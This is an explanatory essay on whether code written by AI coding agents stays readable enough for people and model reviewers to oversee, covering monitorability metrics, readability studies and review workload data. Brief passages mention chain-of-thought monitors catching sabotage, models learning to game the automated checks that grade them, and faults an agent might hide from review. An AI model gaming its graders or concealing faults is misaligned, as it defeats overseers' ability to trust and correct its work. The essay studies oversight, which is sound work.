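# Keeping code written by AI agents readable enough to oversee

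## What it means for code to be readable enough to oversee

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes to a software project with little step-by-step direction. Software teams have long asked a second engineer to read each change before it takes effect, and the companies that rely most on agents still do, often with another AI model as an extra reader. This protects against harmful changes only if readers can recognize them. Code is readable enough to oversee when readers can reliably tell from the text, in the time available, whether a change does something harmful. Most of the difficulty is in specifying what readers have to find out, from what material, and how fast.

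Anthropic states in its stock-market filing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, put the AI-generated share of his company's new code at 75% in April. Both figures are self-reported, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution".

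### One change, from task to execution

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to let customers pay part of an order with a voucher. The agent searches the project, edits the checkout files, writes a few tests and runs them. The engineer can interrupt it while it works, and she can refuse a risky command if the tool asks for confirmation first. *Position*, a 2026 paper on what coding agents owe their users, calls such moments control points. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in the paper that current agents lack a principled way to offer control points, which can leave the user to accept or reject a plan that the agent has already carried out.

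The agent runs its own scripts and tests as it works, usually before anyone has read them, so a review of the finished change comes too late to stop them. The damage they can do is limited by the access the engineer gave the agent to files, passwords and the network.

The agent produces a diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes without the rest of the codebase. The engineer can read the diff on her own machine and throw it away. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers at OpenAI also have a model review their work before they upload anything.

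Next she, or the agent itself, opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. Agents started over 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Opening the request typically starts the project's tests and a linter, a program that checks source code against fixed rules without running it. A team can set the project to block the change if any check fails.

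At OpenAI a model reviews every pull request automatically, and Anthropic runs its own model reviewer on nearly every one, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). These reviewers mostly advise. Anthropic's tool does not approve pull requests, according to InfoQ (2026), and authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the model's comments. A human reviewer has more power because they can usually withhold approval, though one who is short of time may decide after only a skim.

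Once someone with permission merges the pull request, the change becomes part of the main codebase, and the next release delivers it to customers. The people who run the shop can still hold back a release or return to the previous version, but by then they are usually reacting to what the code has done. Reverting also does not recover money already paid out or data already leaked, which is why reading the code before the merge matters so much.

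### One function written three ways

Suppose the pull request contains a function that subtracts a voucher from a price, both in whole cents. The reviewer has one question about it: can the price fall below zero? If it can, the shop may end up paying people to shop there. Here is a clear version, in the programming language Python:

```python
def discounted_price(price, voucher):
    return max(price - voucher, 0)
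```

The function returns the larger of two numbers, one of which is zero, so the answer is no. A needlessly long version does the same job:

```python
def discounted_price(price, voucher):
    original_price = price
    voucher_amount = voucher
    if voucher_amount > original_price:
        voucher_exceeds_price = True
    else:
        voucher_exceeds_price = False
    if voucher_exceeds_price == True:
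        final_price = 0
    else:
        remaining_price = original_price - voucher_amount
        if remaining_price == 0:
            final_price = 0
        else:
            final_price = remaining_price
    return final_price
```

No single line here is hard. But the reader has to find the three places where `final_price` gets its value, see that only one of them could produce a negative number, and then trace back to the comparison that prevents it. Padding of this sort is a realistic worry: Wang and colleagues show that agents' successful patches on a standard set of real bug reports run consistently longer than the reference solutions. An obscure version goes to the other extreme:

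```python
def discounted_price(a, b):
    return (a - b) & -(a > b)
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so `-(a > b)` is either −1 or 0. The `&` sign combines two numbers bit by bit. In binary, −1 is all ones, so combining it with `a - b` gives `a - b`, while combining 0 with `a - b` gives 0. For every pair of whole numbers, the function therefore returns the difference when the price exceeds the voucher and zero otherwise, as the clear version does.

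### Correctness, readability, legibility, monitorability

A program is correct if it meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do that is separate from the code. The clear, long and obscure versions return the same results, so they either all meet a given specification of what the function returns or all fail it, and no test of those results can distinguish them.

Readability is how easily people can follow the text of the code, as they judge it or as a metric estimates it. The clear version is more readable by any sensible judgement, but a crude metric such as line count could miss the difference because both versions have two lines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on AI-assisted development inside the company, separates correctness from readability by defining good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. The second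 criterion suits maintenance, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve a change needs the answer to her question and may never need to build on the code.

Legibility is how reliably a given reader, with given time and tools, can tell what code does. A graphics programmer may recognise the trick in the obscure version at once, while a competent web developer may need ten minutes and a scratchpad, so if each has thirty seconds, the two lines are legible only to the graphics programmer. The gap narrows if the web developer can run the function on a few values. Wang and colleagues describe a similar split among users of coding agents, in which experienced developers prefer to inspect implementation details and novices rely on plain-language explanations and on what they can see the program do.

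Time matters for machine readers too. Trębacz and colleagues gave their model reviewer smaller and smaller computing budgets and measured its recall, the share of known bugs it found. Recall held up fairly well at first, but as the budget shrank, it dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. A claim that some code is "legible" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who or what is reading the code and how much time the reader has.

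A claim that code is readable enough to oversee also has to specify what the reviewer is checking for. If a voucher has a negative value, say −500 cents, all three versions return the price plus five euros. A reviewer who checked only for prices below zero could understand the clear version perfectly and still not notice that it can overcharge a customer. Whether this is a fault depends on the specification and on whether the rest of the program lets negative vouchers through.

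Monitorability is how reliably a person or a model can answer a stated safety question about code from what they are shown. Even the clear version of the function doesn't show whether a customer can spend the same voucher twice, because that depends on other files that record which vouchers customers have used. Conversely, if the line that calls the obscure version rejects any amount below zero, a reviewer who sees that line can answer the original question without decoding the function. What the reviewer sees therefore matters as much as how readable the code is. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model reviewer that could read the whole repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff.

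### Putting a number on it

A simple measure of monitorability is balanced accuracy at a fixed reading time:

**(share of faulty changes flagged + share of sound changes passed) / 2**

In an invented example, a reviewer has ten minutes to check each of 200 changes. Of these, 100 contain a planted fault that lets a price fall below zero, and the other 100 are sound. She flags 70 of the faulty changes and passes 90 of the sound ones. Her score is the average of the two rates, (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80. Flagging everything or passing everything would score 0.50, as would tossing a coin on average, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.50 to 1.

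Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when faults are rare. If 10 changes in 1,000 are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time, but her balanced accuracy is still 0.50. Balanced accuracy, however, hides the number of false alarms. On the same 1,000 changes, the reviewer from the example would catch 7 of the 10 faults and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 sound changes. Her precision, the share of her warnings that are right, would be 7 in 106, or under 7%, while her balanced accuracy would still be 0.80. A reviewer who flagged 95% of faulty changes and passed 65% of sound ones would also score 0.80, although she would miss 5 faults in 100 instead of 30. Anyone who reports balanced accuracy should also report the share of faulty changes flagged and the share of sound changes passed.

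Fixing the reading time makes the comparison fair. One could plant the same fault in the clear, long and obscure versions, give them to similar reviewers with limits of two, ten and thirty minutes, and compare the scores. In the obscure version, a single edit from `>` to `!=` creates the fault, making the price negative whenever the voucher exceeds it.

The measure is close to what Wang and colleagues call verifiability, the expected agreement between a human verifier's judgement and the true verdict, but it also takes time into account and gives faulty and sound changes equal weight. Both measures need cases where someone already knows the true verdict. These can come from planted faults or from bugs that engineers found earlier, but a good score on either is weak evidence that reviewers would catch kinds of fault that nobody thought to include.

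### From reasoning traces to code

The term monitorability comes from research on reasoning traces rather than code. Many current models write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other models to check these traces for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI define the term as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is acting harmfully. They stress that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent's output. For example, a truthful output in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that does not know French, even if it contains all the information the monitor needs.

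Guan and colleagues multiply the two shares that balanced accuracy averages. The reviewer in the example would get 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, a coin-tossing monitor gets 0.25, and one that flags everything gets zero. Multiplying lowers the score more when a monitor does well on one share and badly on the other, but an average is easier to read. Neither score depends on how common faults are, which suits Guan and colleagues because they compare models that misbehave at different rates. Researchers have not settled on one formula. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that counts only how often the monitor catches the behaviour, relative to the minimum it should catch, so a monitor that flagged everything would get full marks.

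The OpenAI definition carries over to code almost word for word, with a diff in place of the trace and a question about the program in place of one about the agent, but the evidence changes more. A reasoning trace only partly records what went on inside the model. Guan and colleagues accept this, arguing that a trace can be useful without being faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) accordingly scores traces on whether a human can follow the reasoning and on coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same answer. Code has complete coverage in principle, because the source, together with the libraries and settings it depends on, determines what the machine will do with a given input. But a diff leaves out most of the source, libraries and settings, so the reviewer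 sees only part of what determines the program's behavior.

Monitoring a model's reasoning and reviewing its code also involve different questions. Monitoring is often meant to establish motive or influence, such as whether the model used the hint or meant to cheat. Code is poor evidence of motive. A missing check on the voucher looks the same whether the agent made a mistake or intended harm, but the reviewer can block the change without knowing which. She does, however, have to consider how the program behaves on every input it might receive.

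OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better, in almost every setting studied, than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Code is an action or an output, so a reviewer who has only the diff is in a similar position to the weaker monitors. However, the average includes many tests about hints, flattery and bias, where the output alone holds little evidence either way. The test closest to code review gave an agent a snapshot of OpenAI's own codebase, a real task and a malicious side-task, and asked the monitor to look for credible signs of sabotage. Even there the monitor was judging an agent's conduct, so the result supports keeping the reasoning next to the diff where it exists, but doesn't show how well a careful reader can judge what a program does from its source.

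Training also treats reasoning traces and code differently. OpenAI describes the reasoning trace as a private workspace where the model isn't penalized for what it writes, in the hope that it will have no reason to disguise anything there. But developers train models to write code by grading it with automated checks, which rewards whatever satisfies the grader. Trębacz and colleagues watch for models learning to game or avoid their own checks, but concede they have no clean way to measure this directly. As a proxy, they compare how often their reviewer finds actionable problems in the agent's pull requests and in those written by people.

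## How readable model-written code is today

Model-written code gets about the same automatic readability scores as human-written code. Experiments with human readers are harder to summarise, because their results often depend on something the scores leave out, such as whether the reader helped write the code. It helps to know what the scores measure before using them to judge how well people can oversee an agent's work.

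### Ratings, learned scores and counts

The most direct way to measure readability is to have programmers rate short snippets of code or sort them into readable and unreadable. This is slow, and a rater can find a snippet easy to read but still be wrong about what it does.

A learned score is a statistical model that predicts such ratings from features a program can compute. According to *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), Buse and Weimer built the first one from 25 features, including indentation and line length. Later scores also used features of the wording, such as whether the comments match the code.

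Structural counts need no raters at all. The simplest are the number of lines and the share of them that are comments. A more elaborate one is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a piece of code:

**M = E − N + 2P**

The calculation uses a graph of the code. Each node is a stretch of code that runs from start to finish without branching, and each edge is a possible step from one node to the next. M is the complexity, E the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function.

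The long version of the voucher function from the previous section has nine nodes:

1. the two copied inputs and the first `if`
2. `voucher_exceeds_price = True`
3. `voucher_exceeds_price = False`
4. the second `if`
5. `final_price = 0`
6. the subtraction and the third `if`
7. `final_price = 0` again
8. `final_price = remaining_price`
9. the `return`

The eleven edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4, 4→5, 4→6, 5→9, 6→7, 6→8, 7→9 and 8→9, so M = 11 − 9 + 2 × 1 = 4. For a single function built from simple `if` statements, a quicker way to get M is to add one to the number of `if` statements.

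The clear version and the obscure version, which uses a bitwise trick, each have one node and no edges, so both score M = 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, the lowest possible value. Cyclomatic complexity correctly rates the long version as more tangled, but it can't distinguish the clear version from the obscure one, which is harder to read.

### Five models against human programmers

In their May 2026 study, Ye and colleagues collected 2,735 programming tasks, each with a human-written solution from before 2022, and had five models solve them. All of the code is in Python, and the human solutions are 5 to 100 lines long.

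A thousand of the tasks are functions from open-source projects in the World of Code archive. The researchers rewrote each function's description as a plain instruction that the model could follow without seeing the rest of the project. The other 1,735 tasks are short, self-contained programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. For these, the human solution was the one with the most upvotes.

The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model's code scored strictly higher than the human's:

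| Model | Open-source functions | LeetCode puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 64.70% | 50.29% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 60.60% | 49.50% |
| GPT-5 | 55.70% | 41.76% |
| Claude-4.6 | 55.00% | 57.75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.30% | 55.10% |
| All five | 57.46% | 51.15% |

Every model scored higher than people on the open-source functions, though Qwen 3.5 did so only slightly. On the puzzles, models and people scored about the same overall, but GPT-5 scored lower than people. Across all 13,263 matched pairs, the difference between models and people was statistically significant but small (effect size r = 0.104). Scores varied far more with the type of code than with whether a person or a model wrote it. Human puzzle solutions scored about 3.3 points higher on average than human open-source functions, while the gap between models and people was 0.37 points on the open-source functions and 0.10 on the puzzles.

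Ye and colleagues suggest that programmers have settled on concise solutions to well-known puzzles, which leaves models little to improve. The choice of human code probably also contributes, because the most popular of many solutions to a puzzle is likely to be unusually good, while the open-source functions are ordinary working code. The researchers also had no tests for the open-source functions, so some of the readable code that models wrote for them may be wrong.

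The scores come from a statistical model that Ye and colleagues built for the study. They started with 61 features covering wording, formatting, information density and visual layout, kept the ones that best predicted human judgements, and combined them into a single number. They validated the model on 360 snippets that human experts had already labelled as readable or not. A version with 21 features matched the experts' labels on 74.4% of the snippets, and one with 25 features on 77.5%. The paper reports no similar check on model-written code.

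An error rate of about one in four is tolerable if the errors are random, because they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a bias toward one kind of author would remain. Such a bias is plausible because a version using only formatting features matched the experts on 72.9% of the snippets, almost as many as the 21-feature version. The score may therefore rate model-written code as more readable for its neat layout, even when its logic is convoluted.

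Two of the researchers examined 1,000 of the pairs and recorded what made the lower-scoring snippet in each pair hard to read. They used the best-scoring of the five model outputs for each task, so the problems they found in model code persist in the models' better work.

The main problems in human code were missing comments, with 60 cases against 10 in model code, and inconsistent style, with 58 against 15. The most common problem in model code was excessive complexity, with 48 cases against 41 in human code, followed by comments that repeat the code, with 24 against 3. Poor naming was about equally common in both. The researchers also found three problems in model code that weren't on their original list: unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries, several variables that do the same job, and unnecessary blank lines. The long voucher function has redundant variables because it copies both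 of its inputs for no reason.

These counts are surprisingly low for 1,000 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why, so they are better evidence of the mix of problems than of how often each occurs. The mix matters for oversight because a formatting tool can fix inconsistent style automatically, but someone has to understand convoluted logic before simplifying it.

Asking for readable code helps a little. Ye and colleagues gave Claude-4.6 sixteen different prompts for each of 328 short problems, adding or removing seven kinds of information. When they started from a bare task description, adding a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid significantly improved readability scores, but adding a persona, examples or the name of the problem type did not. When they started from a prompt with all seven kinds of information, only removing the function signature, which specifies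 the function's name and inputs, made a significant difference. The contents of the prompt explained less than 30% of the variation in scores.

Users can also ask for a cleaner version afterwards, but Ye and colleagues point out that a user usually has to read the first version to know what to ask for, which takes the effort that readable code was supposed to save.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

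In June 2026, Gao, He and colleagues tried to make models write more readable code by altering their hidden states (*Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*). A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. It encodes information about the text so far. The method looks for directions in the space of hidden states that correspond to readable code and shifts the model's hidden states along them.

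Gao and colleagues treat readability as three properties: plenty of comments, clear names and low cyclomatic complexity. For each property they prepare pairs of snippets, one good and one bad, feed both to the model and subtract one hidden state from the other. They then find the direction along which these differences vary most. They search for all three directions together and require them to be at right angles to each other, so that a push for more comments interferes less with naming or structure. When the model runs, they add the directions to the hidden state *h* at chosen layers:

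**h′ = h + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃**

Each *d* is a direction, and each *c* sets how strongly to push along it. The model's weights stay the same, so a user who wants more comments and doesn't care about names could change the *c* values without retraining.

Gao and colleagues tested this on three fairly small open models. Stronger steering made the models more likely to give the desired answer to questions such as whether a snippet has good naming conventions, and to favour the readable snippet in a pair over the unreadable one. They present these gains as curves and report no human ratings of the code. At the settings they recommend, correctness fell by 0.79% for a DeepSeek model, 0.95% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.28% for CodeLlama, and it tended to fall further with stronger steering. However, they measured correctness by asking each model to pick the right program from a list, which is weak evidence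 of how often programs written by the steered model would fail.

One example in their dataset shows how hard it is to agree on what readable code should look like. To illustrate good commenting, it adds a comment to a function that reverses the words in a sentence, explaining that the code splits the text into words, reverses their order and joins them again. The function is one line long and clearly does this, so Ye and colleagues could reasonably count the comment as redundant, but a beginner might still find it helpful. Gao and colleagues use this kind of disagreement to argue for adjustable steering. They give an illustrative example of four users, the last of whom still objects after the code has changed to suit the other three, but the paper doesn't test how much real readers disagree.

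### What people manage to do with the code

Experiments that give readers a task are closer to what oversight requires. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short Java programming tasks. Each participant solved one task alone and another with a chat model, and read only the description of the third. The researchers then planted small faults, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, in the participant's two solutions and in a solution to the third task that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

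| Code | Faults found | Average time | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| New to the participant | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Much of the difference between the first two rows seems to come from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own solutions, but for only 34.3% of those in the solutions written with the model. Those who copied more of the model's code, or pasted in more of the task description instead of writing their own prompts, took longer to find each fault. The model saved participants about ten minutes of programming time on average, far more than the half minute they lost looking for faults, but they also found fewer faults.

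The largest drop is between code that participants had prompted a model to write and code that was new to them. This is weak evidence about model-written code in particular, because a model had also written the unseen solutions for two of the three tasks. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen solution as an example, not knowing that a model had written it.

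A person reviewing an agent's pull request is often in the position described by the last row. Those participants had one short function to review and a description of what it should do. They missed a third of the faults even though they knew the function contained some, which a reviewer ordinarily doesn't know.

Reviewing is harder still if the person who used the agent doesn't know the code either. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users did substantially worse on questions about their own code. Alakmeh and colleagues, however, found no major difference in 21 participants' comprehension when they worked with and without AI. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that beginners may have particular trouble understanding model-written code.

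The best evidence that model-written code isn't harder to work with comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. New participants then received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. There was also no significant difference in the quality of the extended code, as measured by an automatic score that deducts points for known structural problems.

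The experiment found no maintainability penalty, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate one. It also took place in late 2024, when most participants used assistants that completed lines or answered questions in a chat. Borg and colleagues saw no one hand the whole task to an autonomous agent, so a person had usually shaped the code as it was written. Structural counts from real projects look less reassuring: Borg and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, in which code complexity and warnings from automatic checks rose substantially, though the projects also produced code faster.

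These results are consistent with the near-equal readability scores. For a function or a small feature, model-written code doesn't appear to be much harder to follow than human-written code. Unfamiliarity is the greater handicap, and when the code is delegated to a model, the person named as its author is unfamiliar with it too, not just the reviewer.

### Whether tidy code invites trust

Some engineers think the neatness of model-written code makes it harder to review. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives several reasons for the difficulty, the first of which is unrelated to neatness. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it, because otherwise the change will probably fail. But if an agent's change has already passed its tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it.

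She may also believe that she understands it when she doesn't. Spinellis cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their performance, and the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate how well they understand mechanisms such as sewing machines and can openers. He argues that models make this worse. A colleague who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing a human programmer's mistake, but a model produces likely-looking text, so its faults look plausible too. He also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check their work too little.

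His evidence comes from general psychology and from automation in other fields, but the studies of code support some steps of his argument. Ye and colleagues' counts suggest that model-written code tends to be tidier than human-written code, with fewer missing comments and fewer style problems. They also found no significant difference in readability scores between solutions that passed the tests and those that failed (p = 0.27). A reviewer who checks code less carefully because it looks neat is therefore relying on a poor guide to whether it works.

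The evidence is mixed on whether people know how well they understand model-assisted code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they understood a solution better found its faults faster, and each extra point on a five-point scale went with 19.6% less time per fault. But 27 of the 33 who gave ratings put their understanding of the model-assisted solution at four or five, and participants missed a fifth of the faults in those solutions.

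An eye-tracking experiment offers some evidence against automation bias. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the same passage for longer when it had the label, by as much as 60% for one 25-line passage. One game developer said that if a person writes something strangely complex, there's probably a reason for it, whereas the same complexity from an AI looks suspicious. A test manager reported trusting AI on logic and paying little attention to labelled code, but the eye tracker still recorded extra time on the labelled passages.

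Khojah and colleagues found that the label didn't change how far reviewers' eyes jumped between points, their measure of thoroughness. Reviewers who said they had been more careful had mostly just looked for longer. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't measure how many the reviewers found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped.

The experiment also doesn't test Spinellis's claim about plausible-looking faults, because it changes what reviewers believe about the author and keeps the code's appearance the same. Tidy code may plausibly make reviewers less careful by its form itself, but none of the experiments described here compares the same fault in a tidy and an untidy version of a function. Spinellis's point that the need to understand the code is missing is more secure, because it follows from how review works.

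### A fault in code that looked fine

In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (2026), Erik Doernenburg, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a fault of the kind Spinellis has in mind. He used agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a project's automated builds are passing. The application already worked with GitHub, a similar service.

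Both services accept a token, a secret string that shows who is making a request, but neither needs one for public information. In Swift, the application's language, `String?` means text that may be absent, and `String` means text that must be there. The agent wrote functions that prepare requests to GitLab and declared the token as `String` in all of them, so every function required one. The code compiled, and Doernenburg thought it looked fine on a quick scan.

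Those functions are easy to read, but a reviewer can't spot the fault without knowing that the token should be optional. She could learn this from the existing GitHub code or from GitLab's documentation. The wrong declaration differs from the right one by a single question mark, so a readability score based on layout, wording or branches would be almost the same for both.

The problem appeared when Doernenburg asked for a screen that would use the functions without a token, and the compiler rejected the result. He pasted the error message back to the agent, which wrote `apiToken ?? ""` in the call to supply an empty string when there is no token. This compiled and more or less worked, but it gave the program a second way to represent a missing token. Any code that checks only whether a token is present will now accept an empty one. The change also removed the compiler error, which had been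 the clearest sign that something was wrong. The right solution was to add the missing question mark to the function declarations.

Doernenburg also saw an agent propose a cache that the program didn't need and write complicated logic for a situation that can't arise in GitLab. The agent rebuilt web addresses in several places instead of using existing functions, and often left out an option that the application needs for testing.

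He calls all this an anecdote. The trouble with the token arose in his first attempt, which used the model Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 4.5 later gave him better code that needed less rework, though he still wouldn't call it high quality. The duplicated address-building code still matters because Ye and colleagues recorded only two cases of duplication in model-written code. They examined functions one at a time, and a function that repeats code from elsewhere in the project can look good on its own.

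## When code arrives faster than people can review it

A reviewer would spot duplicated code like Doernenburg's by checking the change against the rest of the codebase, which takes time. A company whose agents triple the number of changes doesn't get three times as many reviewers, so oversight can fail even if every line is clear.

### How fast people can read code

Figures for careful reading speed come from research on code inspection, a more formal predecessor of pull-request review. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that reviewing at 200 lines an hour or less was effective, which it defined as catching more than half of the defects. The data came from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own small exercises. The rate is only a rough guide, because someone new to the code may need longer and repetitive code may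 take much less time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average developer at one software company changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would have taken about 26 hours in early 2025 and 63 hours in April 2026, over a third of a 160-hour working month. Some of those lines are deletions or routine edits that need little attention. But even at this careful rate, reviewers in the 2009 data missed a large share of the defects.

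### Faults that no single diff contains

Some faults appear only when two changes are combined. Suppose the online shop's discount function rejects negative vouchers. One agent removes that check because only the checkout page calls the function, and that page already does the same check. On the same day, another agent lets customer-service staff apply vouchers from their own screen, which calls the discount function and relies on it to reject negative values. Each change is sound given the code its reviewer sees. After both merge, a clerk who enters a voucher of −500 cents adds five euros to a customer's bill.

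To catch this, a reviewer has to know about the other pull request, and the number of pairs to consider grows faster than the number of changes. *n* changes make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 changes make 4,950 pairs and 300 make 44,850. Most pairs involve unrelated code, so the risk grows more slowly than the number of pairs, but someone has to know the system well enough to tell which pairs matter.

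Reviewers' attention is limited too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the size of a change and how its edits were spread across files affected how well reviewers found defects. It also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. Fatigue or habit could explain this, but the reviewers could also have learned that the agent's code was usually good.

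### A company that set out to double its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits, which makes it an unusually favourable case. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI.

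He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design, because early AI users already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues and a direct comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be 1.30 / 1.10, or about 18%. The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months.

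This comparison measures the effect of AI only if the developers who adopted it would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat relative to the comparison group before they started, which supports the assumption. But a developer who changed how they worked for another reason in the same month they adopted AI could still distort the result.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In the researchers' preferred model, output at April 2026 levels of use was 1.46 times the earlier level. The raw average rose further, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, because it includes company-wide trends. Two stricter methods gave smaller one-step estimates that were not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

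The company-wide figures on who reviewed pull requests don't come from this design. They are simple trends over time, so other changes at the company may have contributed to them:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

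The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its level then. If the earlier shares in the table also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because the total grew and the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%.

The number of pull requests that received a written human comment also rose by about 1.7 times, nearly in line with the number of reviewers, so the average reviewer commented on about as many as before. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers' written feedback didn't keep up with the code, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading of a simple change.

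Changes that did get a commented human review also had to wait longer. Before the surge, 90% of them finished the whole process within about 63 hours of the first edit. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered because the company let more changes skip this queue through AI review and automatic approval. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends largely on how well AI models review code, which a later section covers.

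### How many more lines each reviewer faced

The pull requests also got longer. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so a quick estimate of the growth in lines per reviewer is:

**2.0 × (61 / 35) ≈ 3.5**

This is only approximate because the median is the size of the middle pull request, while a reviewer's total reading depends on all of them, especially the largest. Suppose three pull requests have 10, 35 and 700 lines. If the middle one grows to 61 lines, the median rises by 74%, but the total rises by only 3%.

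He and colleagues also report average monthly lines and pull requests per developer, after capping the largest 1% of pull requests so that a few huge imports don't dominate. On these figures, the average pull request grew from about 247 lines to 288, and the number of lines per reviewer grew by a factor of roughly 2.3 to 2.4. The median is a better guide to how much longer a typical pull request has become, but the average is better for estimating how much code there is to read in total. Both estimates include pull requests that no person reviewed, so the amount that people read probably grew by less.

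### Whether quality fell

The company's share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. It should have risen if lighter review had let many more faults through. He et al. also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. These developers opened more bug fixes in the following days, but also more new features. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, and neither difference was statistically significant.

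Results from open-source projects are similar. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared merged pull requests by agents and people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely, though most of the differences were not significant.

He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. People don't revert faults they haven't noticed, and they may notice fewer when review is less careful. Safer changes may also be more likely to be labelled as AI-created. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but without the company's issue tracker the researchers couldn't tell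 whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones. Oversight is also meant to catch rare, serious faults, including ones that an agent has tried to hide, and a handful of those would barely change the revert rate.

### Who reviews agents' work on GitHub

In May 2026, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, published a study of 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a common measure of popularity. Most had no recorded review:

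| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.38% | – |
| AI only | 7,625 | 22.70% | 58.77% |
| Human only | 1,316 | 3.92% | 10.14% |
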